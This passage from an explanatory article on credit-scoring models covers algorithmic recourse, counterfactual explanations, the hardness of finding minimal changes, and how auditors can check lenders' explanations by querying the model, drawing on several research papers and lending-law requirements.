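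True responsiveness can be higher than the score, although Cheon and colleagues also describe the score as an upper bound because a real person may face constraints the bank doesn't know about. If the 24-year-old could afford to pay off only one loan, her only option would be to go down to two loans, and the score would rise from 2/3 to 1. The bound does hold for a score of 0, because removing options can't create one that works.

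### Proving that nothing would help

If every feature scores 0, the applicant may still get the loan by changing several features together. Otherwise she has a fixed prediction, which means that no change open to her would reverse the decision. Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction without Preclusion*, call the test for this recourse verification. It queries the whole reachable set, combinations included, and has three possible results:

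- yes, as soon as one reachable input gets the desired decision;
- no, once every reachable input has failed to get it;
- no verdict, if the inputs tried so far have failed but some remain untried.

Fixed predictions can come from a perfectly ordinary model. Kothari and colleagues give an example with 150 past borrowers and two features:

| Applied before | Age 60 or over | Did not repay | Repaid | Most accurate prediction |
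|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 10 | 25 | will repay |
| no | yes | 11 | 25 | will repay |
| yes | no | 12 | 25 | will repay |
| yes | yes | 27 | 15 | will not repay |

The most accurate model predicts the majority outcome in each row. People in the last row can't become first-time applicants again or drop below 60, so each person's reachable set contains only their current input. All 42 have fixed predictions, including the 15 who repaid. An accuracy check wouldn't reveal the problem, because no other model based on these two features is more accurate.

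A person can also be unable to reverse a decision even when they can change many of the model's inputs. In a similar example by Cheon and colleagues, the most accurate model refuses everyone aged 60 or over but approves younger people who have saved at least 60 thousand. An older applicant who reads that savings matter could save for years without changing the decision.

To build the list of reachable inputs, Kothari and colleagues use an off-the-shelf optimisation program. It finds the smallest permitted change, adds the resulting input to the list, excludes that change and repeats until no permitted changes are left. Because this step doesn't use the model, the bank can keep the list after retraining the model and only repeat the queries. The bank can also save work by starting with short, incomplete lists and completing them only for people whose short list contains no input that the model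 approves.

Programs designed to suggest changes usually can't determine whether a valid change exists. Kothari and colleagues describe two failures. A program may return a change that breaks a constraint, as when gradient descent returns half a guarantor. It may also miss a change that exists, for example because it searches only people already in the data. When such a program finds nothing, the applicant still doesn't know whether some valid change would reverse the decision.

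If the bank includes only constraints that apply to everyone, a finding that no change would reverse the decision is reliable, since a real person has fewer options than those constraints allow. But when verification does find a change that would reverse it, this particular person may not be able to make that change. Kothari and colleagues therefore recommend using such an audit to flag harmful models, not to certify safe ones.

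### When a full list is feasible

The 24-year-old has four possible loan counts and two possible guarantor entries, so her reachable set has eight inputs. Ten yes/no features that can each go from no to yes give 1,024 inputs, 20 give about a million, and 30 give about a billion. Full enumeration therefore suits forms where a person can change about a dozen features, each with few possible values.

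Constraints considerably shorten the list of changes to try. Credit datasets often split a count into several yes/no columns, such as whether a person has at least 2, 3, 5 or 7 accounts. These four columns have 16 combinations, but only five make sense, because anyone who meets one threshold also meets all the lower ones.

A feature such as income has too many values to list, unless the model is a tree ensemble and the bank can use its thresholds to group the values into a finite number of ranges. If the model is monotone and the features can move independently, the bank needs only one query to check whether a refusal can be reversed. It sets every feature to its most favourable attainable value, and if the result is still a refusal, no attainable change can reverse the decision.

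In other cases, Cheon and colleagues sample. Their program draws a random change within each feature's own limits, checks it against the constraints that tie features together, discards it if it breaks one, and continues until it has $N$ reachable inputs. If the model approves $S$ of them, an approximate confidence interval for the responsiveness score is

$$\tilde\mu \pm \kappa\sqrt{\frac{\tilde\mu(1-\tilde\mu)}{N+\kappa^2}}, \qquad \tilde\mu = \frac{S + \kappa^2/2}{N+\kappa^2},$$

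where $\kappa$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence and 2.58 for 99%. Estimating a score near one half to within 0.05 takes 381 samples at 95% confidence. Estimating it to within 0.01 takes 9,600.

Cheon and colleagues used 500 samples per feature and state that if none of them reverses the decision, the true score is at most 0.01 with 99% confidence. Their formula gives a limit of about 0.016, and they seem to have used half the width of the interval instead of its upper end. Their conclusion is still right, because the exact limit in this case is $1 - 0.01^{1/500}$, or about 0.0092.

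Changing a feature might still get a loan approved even if 500 randomly sampled values of that feature all fail. If 0.5% of its values would work, 500 samples miss all of them about 8% of the time, and the applicant needs only one. The failed samples can justify telling her that the feature is unpromising, but calling it useless requires testing every value or knowing something about the model, such as monotonicity or a Lipschitz constant, that rules out the untested values.

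### What happens to refused borrowers

Cheon and colleagues applied this to three public lending datasets: 5,842 applications for home equity credit, 1,000 German loan applications, and 120,268 records from the Give Me Some Credit competition. They made the features discrete so they could enumerate every option, and trained a logistic regression, a random forest and a set of boosted trees on each dataset. Then they worked out what each refused person could do. The figures are percentages of those refused.

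| Data and model | One change is enough | Needs several changes | Fixed prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity, logistic regression | 41.0 | 36.8 | 22.2 |
| Home equity, random forest | 31.7 | 37.0 | 31.3 |
| Home equity, boosted trees | 25.3 | 21.6 | 53.1 |
| German, logistic regression | 74.2 | 18.3 | 7.4 |
| German, random forest | 48.0 | 23.4 | 28.6 |
| German, boosted trees | 68.2 | 20.0 | 11.8 |
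| Give Me Some Credit, logistic regression | 72.4 | 12.0 | 15.6 |
| Give Me Some Credit, random forest | 93.2 | 6.6 | 0.2 |
| Give Me Some Credit, boosted trees | 76.0 | 12.5 | 11.5 |

The constraints ruled out only changes that are impossible for everyone, so the true share of people who cannot reverse the decision is probably higher. That share also depends heavily on the model. On the home equity data, all three models refused between 56% and 59% of applicants, but boosted trees left more than twice as many of them unable to reverse the decision as logistic regression did. No model type was consistently better. The random forest had the most fixed predictions on the German data and almost none on Give Me Some Credit, so a lender has to check the model it uses.

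Cheon and colleagues also tested the usual practice of naming the features with the highest attribution scores, taking the top four by SHAP and by LIME for each refused person. With logistic regression on the home equity data, 77.3% of the SHAP lists and 92.7% of the LIME lists contained no feature that could reverse the decision on its own.

Those figures overstate the fault of the methods, because 59% of the refused people in that group had no single change that would work. No list could have helped them in this sense. A fairer comparison is between the share of people who received at least one useful feature and the share who could have:

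| Data and model | Could have received one | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity, logistic regression | 41.0% | 22.7% | 7.3% |
| Home equity, boosted trees | 25.3% | 17.7% | 6.8% |
| German, logistic regression | 74.2% | 0.0% | 8.3% |
| German, boosted trees | 68.2% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit, logistic regression | 72.4% | 53.2% | 34.5% |
| Give Me Some Credit, boosted trees | 76.0% | 56.7% | 58.2% |

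On this measure, SHAP does reasonably well on two of the datasets, helping between 55% and 75% of the people it could have helped. It helps almost nobody on the German data, where a person can change only 9 of the 36 features, so a list of four can easily fill up with features like age and past delinquency.

One obvious fix is to remove the unchangeable features before picking the top four. For logistic regression on the German data, this raised SHAP's share from 0% to 34.9%, still less than half of what was possible. Changing a feature may not change the decision for a particular person, even if people can change that feature in principle.

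Lists based on responsiveness scores contained only useful features in every case, but this was guaranteed because the study used the same queries to build and evaluate the lists. The study's useful evidence concerns SHAP and LIME, and the number of people no list can help.

### Features that help only in part of their range

In a follow-up, Cheon and colleagues kept the continuous features of Give Me Some Credit and sampled possible changes for the 23,459 people whom a boosted-tree model refused. One of them was using 99% of their available credit. The model would approve them at any level below 50.4% or between 65.1% and 67.7%, so cutting their use to 66% would work but cutting it to 55% would not. Another applicant, with a monthly income of 4,100, could get the loan only by earning at least 581 less.

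Fewer than 7% of the SHAP and LIME lists contained even one feature that would reverse the decision by itself when moved in the direction most people expect, and would keep it reversed beyond some threshold. No list consisted entirely of such features. A lender could avoid much of this problem by training a monotone model. Otherwise, the lender has to tell people how much to change a feature and in which direction, and it can get both from the queries.

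### Searching outwards

When the reachable set is too large to list, the bank can look for the nearest input with a different decision, meaning the one that changes the fewest features. The simplest method, ball search, queries every input that differs from the applicant's in one feature, then every input that differs in two, and so on.

Ball search tries every change to one feature, then every change to two, and so on until the decision reverses. With 50 yes/no features, there are 50 ways to change one, 1,225 ways to change two and 19,600 ways to change three, so finding a nearest change of three features takes up to 20,875 queries. That is far fewer than the $2^{50}$ possible inputs, about a million billion, and the search also proves that no smaller change exists. But the number of queries rises steeply with the size of the change and the number of features. A nearest change of five features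 takes up to 2.4 million queries, and a change of three among 1,000 features takes up to 167 million.

*A query-optimal algorithm for finding counterfactuals* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gets around this for monotone models. If "yes" is the favourable value of every feature, changing a "no" to a "yes" in such a model never turns an approval into a refusal. The method depends on a number $S$, called the model's sensitivity (unrelated to the detection rate). $S$ is the largest number of features on any possible form that would each reverse the decision if changed alone. It is the counterpart of the Lipschitz constant for yes/no features, and it can be small even if the form is long.

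The method imagines a decision tree that reproduces the model exactly, and builds only the branches it needs:

1. Find a short list of features that can settle the decision, meaning that for some combination of their values nothing else on the form matters.
2. Fix those features at the applicant's own values. Query the model with all the remaining features at "no", then with all of them at "yes". If the decisions agree, nothing else can matter for her and the branch ends. If they differ, go back to step 1 with the features that remain.
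3. Change each feature on her branch, one at a time, and query. No feature off the branch can reverse the decision alone.
4. If nothing works, follow the new branch that each changed form leads to, and change a second feature on it. Then try three changes, and so on, until the decision flips.

Suppose a bank's form has 50 yes/no features, and its model approves people who have a steady job and either a guarantor or savings. The applicant has none of the three. Step 1 might return job and guarantor, since having both guarantees approval. With both at "no", the model refuses her whatever the rest of the form contains, so her branch ends after two features. If she changed only her job or only her guarantor answer to "yes", the model would still refuse her.

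If she had a job, however, the decision would depend on her savings, so the branch for that form also contains savings. Changing a second feature on the form gives two answers: get a job and a guarantor, or get a job and build up savings. Ball search could have needed 1,275 queries to find them, while the new method never has to consider most of the other 47 features individually.

For $d$ features and a nearest change of $\Delta$ features, the number of queries is at most

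$$S^{O(\Delta)} \cdot \log d.$$

The $O$ hides a constant, so the formula shows how the cost grows and not how many queries a given form would take. Each branch is short because at most $2S$ rounds of steps 1 and 2 are needed before the decision is settled. The length of the form enters only through its logarithm. The method finds all the nearest changes, with high probability. (The printed pseudocode has its loop condition backwards. The search should continue for as long as it has found nothing.)

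### Why trying one change at a time is slow

The number of queries grows logarithmically with the number of features because one query can change many features at once. If the decision depends on a single unknown feature out of 50, and the applicant has "no" for all of them, a query that changes the first 25 to "yes" shows which half contains the feature. About five more queries, each halving the remaining candidates, identify it. With a million features, the search takes 20 queries in total.

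Neither ball search nor any local search can do this. Blanc and colleagues define a local search as one that starts at the applicant's form and makes each new query by changing exactly one feature of a form it has already queried. Each query therefore changes at most one new feature. They prove that, for a 90% chance of success, a local search needs at least 45 queries with 50 features and at least 900,000 with a million. Many counterfactual search programs work in such small steps.

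Blanc and colleagues also prove a lower limit that applies to every method:

$$S^{\Omega(\Delta)} + \Omega(\log d).$$

The logarithm is unavoidable because $q$ yes/no answers can distinguish at most $2^q$ possibilities. The other term comes from an argument like the one about hidden bumps. A model might approve anyone with at least four favourable features out of 50, and also anyone whose favourable features are exactly one secret combination of three. An applicant with no favourable features can find that combination only by trying it. There are 19,600 combinations of three, so a 90% chance of finding the right one takes at least 17,639 queries. $S$ is 47 for this model, because a refused applicant with exactly three favourable features would be approved if any one of the other 47 became favourable. Ball search takes 20,875 queries, which is close to the best possible when $S$ is this large.

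So the method helps with long forms on which few features matter at a time. It also needs a model that the bank knows to be monotone, since step 2 uses the decisions on the two extreme forms to draw conclusions about every form in between. If the applicant can't change some features, the bank fixes them at her values before it starts, and the model is still monotone in the others. But if constraints tie features together, some of the forms the method queries, and some of the changes it returns, may be impossible.

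### Models for which the problem is hard

Most models aren't monotone, and for many of them finding the nearest change is NP-hard. This means that no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the model, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, collected the known results:

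| Model | Finding the nearest change |
|---|---|
| Monotone classifier | polynomial time |
| Single-layer linear classifier | polynomial time |
| Decision tree | polynomial time |
| Neural network with ReLU units | NP-complete |
| Nearest-neighbour classifier, yes/no features | NP-complete |
| Additive tree ensemble | NP-hard |
| Ensemble of linear classifiers | NP-complete |

The algorithms behind these results can read the model's internals. For example, an engineer with a decision tree can visit every leaf that ends in approval and count how many of the applicant's features would have to change to reach it. Someone limited to queries can't do that and may need far more work even for a small tree. The hardness results also apply to querying, because anyone who holds the model can query it, so a fast query-based method would be a fast method for them too.

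Settling for an approximate answer doesn't get around this. Artelt and colleagues consider a common way of stating the problem, in which a program minimises

$$\bigl(f(x') - y\bigr)^2 + \lambda \cdot \text{cost}(x, x'),$$

where $y$ is the desired output and $\lambda$ sets how much the cost of the change matters. They prove that for small neural networks, tree ensembles and nearest-neighbour models with yes/no features, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a value within even an exponentially large factor of the best one, assuming that P and NP differ. The cost of changing yes/no features can't vary by such a factor, as nobody can change more than 50 of 50 features. What is hard is reaching the desired output in the first place.

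In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) found a similar barrier for the looser problem of identifying the smallest set of features that changes the decision with at least a given probability when their values vary at random. No bounded approximation is possible in general for a single person's decision. But when the problem is averaged over a fixed dataset, such as a bank's applicants, it can be approximated efficiently within a guaranteed constant factor, even for neural networks.

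These results concern the worst case. Artelt and colleagues call for more work on average cases, point out that continuous features are largely unexplored, and suggest settling for a reasonable change instead of the best one. That last suggestion is sensible for the loan applicant, who doesn't care whether a change is provably the nearest if she can make it and it works.

### What heuristic searches miss

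Programs in everyday use are heuristics that follow the model's gradient, evolve better candidates from good ones, or sample at random. According to Artelt and colleagues, such methods usually return a change that works but can't guarantee it is the best. They can also return nothing even when a change exists.

Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, measured how often this happens. They explained 3,755 predictions made by boosted trees and small neural networks on 21 tabular datasets. They compared three heuristics with a formal method that translates the model into logical or arithmetic constraints for a solver. The heuristics were DiCE, Growing Spheres (which samples further and further from the input) and an optimisation method by Wachter and colleagues.

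| Model and heuristic | Failures out of 3,755 | Features changed, mean | Formal method on the same cases, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, DiCE | 1 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Boosted trees, Growing Spheres | 0 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Boosted trees, Wachter | 294 | 20.6 | 2.0 |
| Neural networks, DiCE | 0 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Neural networks, Growing Spheres | 63 | 9.8 | 1.9 |
| Neural networks, Wachter | 398 | 20.1 | 2.0 |

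The formal method found a change every time, so each failure in the table means a heuristic missed a change that existed. DiCE almost never failed, and on neural networks it changed only slightly more features than the formal method. A bank that only wants a suggestion to pass on to an applicant could use DiCE with some confidence. Counting changed features puts the Wachter method at a disadvantage because it can spread a small change over many features, but an applicant would struggle to follow advice about 20 entries on her form.

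The formal method doesn't always find the nearest change either. It guarantees that no part of the change would be enough by itself, but a smaller, quite different change might still exist. On neural networks, it changed more features than DiCE in about a fifth of cases. It also needs access to the model's internals, so the bank could use it but the applicant couldn't.

For the boosted trees, Ignatiev and colleagues also tried to list every nearest change. The program reached its five-minute limit before finishing in 428 of the 3,755 cases. In the others, it found between 1 and 17,697 nearest changes, with a median of 19. A program that returns a single nearest change is therefore usually choosing one of many, without information about which ones the person could make. The bank would do better to collect several and let the applicant choose.

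### What has to stay the same

A recommended change normally works only if every other input stays the same. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) find that nearly all existing methods offer only changes of this kind. They give the example of a classifier that picks an outing from the weather and a friend's favourite activity. On a freezing day with a friend who likes reading, it picks the cinema. If the friend liked skiing, it would pick the mountains, but only while the weather stayed freezing. If the day were hot, by contrast, it would pick the beach whatever the friend liked.

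An applicant would prefer advice that works regardless of the other entries on her form, since those may change while she follows it. Amgoud and Cooper prove that no method can give such advice for every model and every person. For example, if a model approves only people who have exactly one of two credit cards, an applicant with neither can be approved by getting either card, but only if she doesn't also get the other. No change is therefore guaranteed to work for her.

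As a compromise, the formal method of Ignatiev and colleagues returns a list of features to leave alone along with the features to change, and guarantees the new decision whatever values the remaining features take. In the earlier example, it could tell the applicant that a job and a guarantor are enough whether or not she has savings. The list of features to leave alone had a median length of 7 for boosted trees and 17 for neural networks. Without access to the model's internals, the bank could randomly vary the other features around their values in the recommended form and report how often the model still approves the application. Neither approach protects the applicant if the bank retrains the model in the meantime.

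### What the law asks for

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give people they refuse the "principal reasons" for the decision. The consumer finance regulator recommends naming no more than four, so Cheon and colleagues tested lists of four. They say these notices are meant to reveal discrimination, let people correct wrong data, and help them get a better decision in future. The rules don't specify how to choose the reasons, and many lenders use the features with the highest SHAP or LIME scores.

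The lending study shows that this serves the third aim badly, but a list of responsive features couldn't replace it. With logistic regression on the home equity data, 59% of refused people would receive an empty list. And someone refused because of a default that never happened needs to see that entry, even though she can't change it by her own efforts. A lender that wants to meet all three aims has to send the reasons, along with either the changes that would work or a statement that none would.

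Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk AI system has legal or similarly significant effects on them. High-risk systems include those used for credit scoring. The affected person can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Like the American rule, Article 86 concerns the decision already made, and it doesn't require the explanation to include a way to reverse that decision.

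In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled in Case C-203/22, which involved an Austrian woman who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that EU data protection law entitled her to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It added that it could be sufficient to tell her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result, which querying the model can show.

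A bank can meet that description without solving any of the hard problems above, because the court didn't ask for the nearest change. For example, the sweep already done on the loan applicant's debt lets the bank tell her that, with everything else on her form unchanged, no debt between $13,500 and $18,500 would have got her the loan.

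## When an explanation saves queries

A bank can query its own model as often as it likes, but an outsider has to ask the bank for every answer. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether an applicant's sex ever changes the bank's decision. The bank won't hand over the model, but it will process any form the regulator sends. If the bank returns an explanation with each decision, the regulator may need to send fewer forms.

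Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022), in *XAudit*, worked out how many requests an explanation saves. A request is one form sent to the bank, whether the bank answers with a decision alone or adds an explanation. Their auditor asks whether changing one feature changes the model's decisions, across all possible applicants. A pair of forms that differ only in that feature is responsive if the model decides them differently. If no pair is responsive, the auditor must answer "no". If more than a share $s$ of all pairs are responsive, it must answer "yes" with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$. If some pairs are responsive but their share is no more than $s$, either answer is acceptable.

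Without explanations, the auditor can send in random pairs and answer "yes" if any of them is responsive. The number of pairs it needs grows like

$$\frac{1}{s}\log\frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

By the earlier count for clean random queries, an auditor needs 299 pairs, or 598 requests, to detect a share of 1% with 95% confidence. This method works for any model and doesn't require the auditor to trust the bank's stated reasons.

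### One request for a linear model

Now suppose the auditor knows that the model is a linear classifier, which approves an applicant when $w \cdot x + b \ge 0$. With each decision, the bank also returns a counterfactual explanation, the nearest form $x'$ that gets the opposite decision. The shortest route from a point to a flat boundary meets the boundary at a right angle, and the weights $w$ point in exactly that direction. So for some non-zero number $c$,

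$$x' - x = c\,w.$$

A feature is the same in both forms exactly when its weight is zero, so one request settles the question with no chance of error.

In the toy loan model, the applicant earned 30 thousand, owed 16 thousand and scored 0.42. The nearest form that reaches 0.50 has an income of 36.4 thousand and a debt of 12.8 thousand. The changes, +6.4 and −3.2, are in the same proportion as the weights, 0.01 and −0.005. If the form also asked for her sex and the model ignored it, that entry would be the same in both forms.

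The auditor can even reconstruct the whole rule, because $x'$ lies on the boundary. Income counts twice as much as debt, in the opposite direction, and $2 \times 36.4 - 12.8 = 60$, so the bank approves anyone whose doubled income exceeds their debt by at least 60 thousand. Learning a linear classifier from decisions alone takes a number of queries proportional to the number of features.

Much of this advantage disappears if the bank returns scores instead of decisions. The auditor can then submit two forms that differ only in sex and see whether the score changes. For a linear model, those two queries also settle the question, without an explanation. The counterfactual still saves queries if the auditor wants to know about every feature, because it covers them all at once, while plain queries need one more form per feature.

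### Anchors and decision paths

Other explanations save fewer queries. An anchor gives a range for each feature, and the model makes the same decision for at least a stated share of the inputs within those ranges. Suppose the auditor knows that a bank refuses everyone above some debt limit but doesn't know the limit. The bank refuses an applicant who owes 16 thousand and returns the anchor "16 to 25 thousand: refused". The auditor could already infer this from the refusal. An anchor of "14.5 to 25 thousand" would have narrowed down the limit further.

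Yadav and colleagues show that a bank can always return truthful but useless anchors. If it does, and the anchors are perfectly precise, their bound on the number of requests for a linear classifier is the same as without explanations. Their auditor tracks all the weights that fit the answers so far and picks the next form so that either decision rules out about half of them. When an anchor arrives, the auditor also samples up to 30 inputs from the anchor's box and treats them as forms whose decisions it already knows.

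With more typical anchors, this helped a great deal. On the Adult dataset of US census records, the auditor estimated the weights more accurately with less than half as many requests. But the experiment used boxes of a fixed volume around each input and sampled only points with the same decision, so each request gave the auditor up to 31 known decisions instead of one. The auditor therefore learned from many more decisions in total, and somebody had to run the model to confirm that the boxes were right.

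For a decision tree, the natural explanation is the path, which lists the tests that led to the decision. The auditor looks for sex on the path. If it isn't there, the auditor changes the form so that one of the tests comes out the other way, and submits it again. The auditor checks each new form against the paths already seen, so no request returns the same path twice. Once the auditor has seen every path, it knows the whole tree and can prove that the tree never uses sex, which no number of random pairs can prove.

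The worst-case number of requests grows with the size of the tree, but the average was much lower when Yadav and colleagues ran 1,000 audits of each tree:

| Dataset and maximum depth | Nodes in the tree | Nodes that test the feature | Average requests with paths | Average requests with random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, 9 | 188 | 3 | 11 | 248 |
| Adult, 12 | 552 | 18 | 9 | 299 |
| Forest cover, 7 | 119 | 9 | 2 | 17 |
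| Forest cover, 15 | 4,196 | 57 | 2 | 9 |
| Credit default, 9 | 234 | 3 | 17 | 176 |
| Credit default, 15 | 1,030 | 20 | 54 | 905 |

The comparison overstates how much the paths help, because the two auditors stop for different reasons. Random testing stops when a change of sex flips a decision, while the path auditor stops as soon as sex appears on a path. A tree can test sex and then refuse both groups, for example because their past repayment rates differed but were both too low. In that case, the path auditor would answer "yes" even if no pair of forms were responsive.

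### What the single request takes for granted

The one-request result depends on the model being linear. Suppose another bank approves anyone who earns at least 38 thousand or has at least 50 thousand in savings. An applicant earns 37 thousand and has no savings. Her nearest approved form has an income of 38 thousand and no savings. An auditor who believed the model was linear would conclude from this that savings have no effect, even though 50 thousand in savings would also get her the loan.

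The counterfactual must also be allowed to change every feature, including those an applicant can't change. The nearest form in the proof may change sex by a hundredth of a unit, for example. A bank that followed the actionability constraints for recourse would hold sex fixed, so the difference in sex between the two forms would be zero, whatever weight the model gave it. The counterfactual most useful to an applicant can therefore hide the model's use of sex from an auditor.

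Someone also has to find the nearest form. For a linear classifier, the bank can calculate it from the weights without any queries. For a neural network, the problem is NP-hard, and a program that works from queries may need thousands of them. In *SoK*, a review of attacks that use explanations, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) ask researchers to state whether they count requests or runs of the model, because one request for a LIME or SHAP explanation can involve many runs. If each run counts as a query, a SHAP explanation at the settings in Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments would take about 50,000 queries, compared with the 598 for random pairs.

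Finally, the audit works only if the bank answers honestly. If the bank uses a different, fairer model to answer every request, no auditor can detect it. Yadav and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party could hold the model and answer in the bank's place.

### Gradients give away the model

Gradients save requests without shifting much computation to the bank, because one backward pass gives the slope for every feature. For the toy loan model, the gradient gives both weights. The weights and the applicant's score of 0.42 are enough to work out the constant, 0.2, which completes the formula.

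Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, extended this to neural networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Each unit outputs a weighted sum of the features if the sum is positive, and zero otherwise. The network is therefore made of linear pieces, and its gradient changes only where a unit switches on or off. Their algorithm recovers the network as follows:

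1. Pick a random line through the input space and keep halving a stretch of it until two very close inputs have different gradients.
2. Subtract one gradient from the other. The difference is the contribution of the one unit that switched, apart from its sign.
3. Repeat this for every unit, then query the outputs at a few more inputs and solve a set of equations for the signs.

For $h$ hidden units and $d$ features, this takes on the order of $h \log h$ requests if the units' weight vectors are linearly independent. With outputs alone, it takes at least on the order of $dh$ requests.

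Milli and colleagues also tried a simpler method on ordinary image classifiers, training a copy to match the original's outputs and gradients. For a convolutional network that recognises handwritten digits, the copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 requests with gradients, compared with 1,000 without them. For two larger networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, gradients reduced the number of requests only about tenfold.

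A gradient for one of these digit images contains 784 numbers, so it unsurprisingly provides more information than an output. Someone who can only query the model could estimate the gradient by changing one pixel at a time, which would take 785 queries. Estimating ten gradients would take 7,850 queries, while 1,000 ordinary queries gave the same accuracy. Gradients are therefore useful if the bank supplies them, but otherwise ordinary queries are more efficient than estimating gradients.

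The bank may well refuse, since Milli and colleagues meant their result as a warning to companies with secret models. Oksuz and colleagues review 25 studies of attacks that use explanations to copy a model. In one, 1,000 requests with counterfactuals were enough to build a copy that agreed with the original on about 93% of the Adult data. Some explanations leak less. In another study, LIME and SHAP scores for single pixels did not help to copy an image model.

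Customers can lose privacy too. For a linear model, anyone who knows the weights and the averages can work out a customer's data from her SHAP scores. The applicant's income had a SHAP score of −0.10. With a weight of 0.01 per thousand, that score puts her 10 thousand below the average of 40 thousand, so her income must be 30 thousand.

### Checking an explanation by querying

An auditor who doesn't trust the bank's explanations can check them with queries, but the check may take more queries than the explanation saved. Yadav and colleagues consider an anchor with a stated precision, the share of inputs in the box that get the same decision. To estimate the precision to within $\Delta$, their bound requires a number of queries proportional to $1/\Delta^2$. Estimating a single anchor's precision to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 18,400 queries, while random pairs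 would answer the original question about sex with 598. If the bank claims that the decision is the same everywhere in the box, the check takes fewer queries, because 299 without an exception show, with the same confidence, that exceptions make up less than 1% of the box.

Counterfactuals are harder to check. Suppose the bank wants to hide that debt matters. The nearest approved form has an income of 36.4 thousand and a debt of 12.8 thousand, and is at a distance of 7.16 from the applicant's. The bank instead returns a form at a distance of 8, with an income of 38 thousand and her current debt of 16 thousand. The model approves that form, so querying the model on it reveals nothing wrong, and an auditor who compares it with the applicant's form concludes that debt has no effect. The bank's only false claim is that no approved form is nearer.

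Yadav and colleagues propose sampling forms that are closer than the claimed one and checking whether the model approves any of them. In this example, it would approve about 2%, so 147 random queries would expose the lie with 95% probability. With many features, the approved share can be far smaller.

Another check needs fewer queries. The form that the bank returned is right on the boundary, so the auditor can raise its debt to 17 thousand, leave the income at 38 thousand, and query again. The model now refuses, so the two forms are a responsive pair, which proves that debt matters even though the counterfactual was dishonest. An auditor can use any explanation as a hint about where to query. Such hints can't prove that a feature has no effect, though, because a dishonest bank can direct the auditor to forms where changing the feature doesn't change the decision.

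Customers who receive explanations with their decisions usually can't query the model, but they could pool their letters to estimate how many of the explanations are bad. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) studied how many letters this would take. They treat a local explanation as a region around the customer and a simple rule that is supposed to match the model there, such as "people with incomes below 30 thousand and debts above 20 thousand are refused". An explanation is bad if its rule disagrees with the model for more than a chosen share of the people in its region.

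To test a rule, the group needs other customers who fall inside the rule's region. If the region contains one customer in a million, a group with 10,000 letters has only about a 1% chance of finding another customer in it. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of letters needed in the worst case grows almost in proportion to $1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the share of the population in the smallest region.

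These regions can be extremely small. In one of their examples, the data lie on three nested spheres in $d$ dimensions, and the model gives one decision on the middle sphere and the other on the inner and outer ones. Any linear rule for a ball around a point on the outer sphere either misclassifies at least a sixth of the data in the ball or covers at most a fraction $3^{1-d}$ of all the data. With $d = 20$, that fraction is less than one in a billion.

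The constants in the theorem are forgiving, however. With tolerances of 0.01, the bound in the proof is

$$n > \frac{1}{2592}\,\lambda^{-0.92}.$$

For regions that hold one customer in a million, this result rules out only audits with fewer than about 130 letters. The minimum rises to about 84,000 letters when $\lambda = 3^{-19}$ and about two billion when $\lambda = 3^{-29}$. The result is therefore a serious obstacle for images and long forms, but a weak one for forms with only a few entries.

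It also assumes that the auditor can't choose the inputs. An auditor who can query the model can put every query inside the region that one explanation covers, however small. If the rule is wrong for 10% of the region, 29 random queries there have a 95% chance of revealing at least one error. It is still hard to know what realistic applicants in such a small region look like.

This check works only if the explanation includes the region it covers. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg exclude SHAP from their framework because it is unclear what region or rule a SHAP score stands for. An auditor can check a SHAP score only by recomputing it with the same baseline.

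### People who cannot query

The case for explanations is strongest for people who will never run the model. If an explanation helps them predict what the model would do with a changed input, it replaces queries they couldn't have made. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations help people make such predictions. Their participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, or predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000.

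In the counterfactual test, participants saw an input and the model's output, and predicted the output for an altered version of the input. They did this first without explanations and then with them. Hase and Bansal balanced the examples between correct and incorrect model outputs, so that nobody could do well by guessing the true answer. Without explanations, participants were right 63.1% of the time. The table shows how much each kind of explanation changed that:

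| Explanation | Change in accuracy (percentage points, with 95% interval) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +5.3 ± 10.6 | 0.31 |
| Anchors | +5.7 ± 7.9 | 0.14 |
| Similar known case (prototype) | +9.5 ± 8.6 | 0.03 |
| Steps to the decision boundary | +2.5 ± 11.6 | 0.67 |
| All four combined | +7.4 ± 9.4 | 0.12 |

All five changes are positive, so explanations probably help a little, although some of the gain could come from practice. Only the prototype result is statistically significant, and that method explains a model built around prototypes, so it wouldn't work on a bank's existing black box. In a second test, participants predicted the model's outputs for new inputs. When Hase and Bansal combined the responses from both tests and grouped them by type of data, LIME improved accuracy on the census data by 11.3 points (p = 0.014). The prototype and LIME results were the only significant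 ones out of 20 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one.

The decision-boundary explanations are close to a printed list of query results. They change the input one step at a time until the decision flips and show the model's output at each step. Seeing these steps did little to help people predict the effect of other changes, so a bank that prints what-if answers should choose changes its customers are likely to be considering.

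Participants also rated the explanations, but their ratings didn't predict which ones helped in the counterfactual test, so a bank can't find out whether its explanations work by asking customers if they like them.

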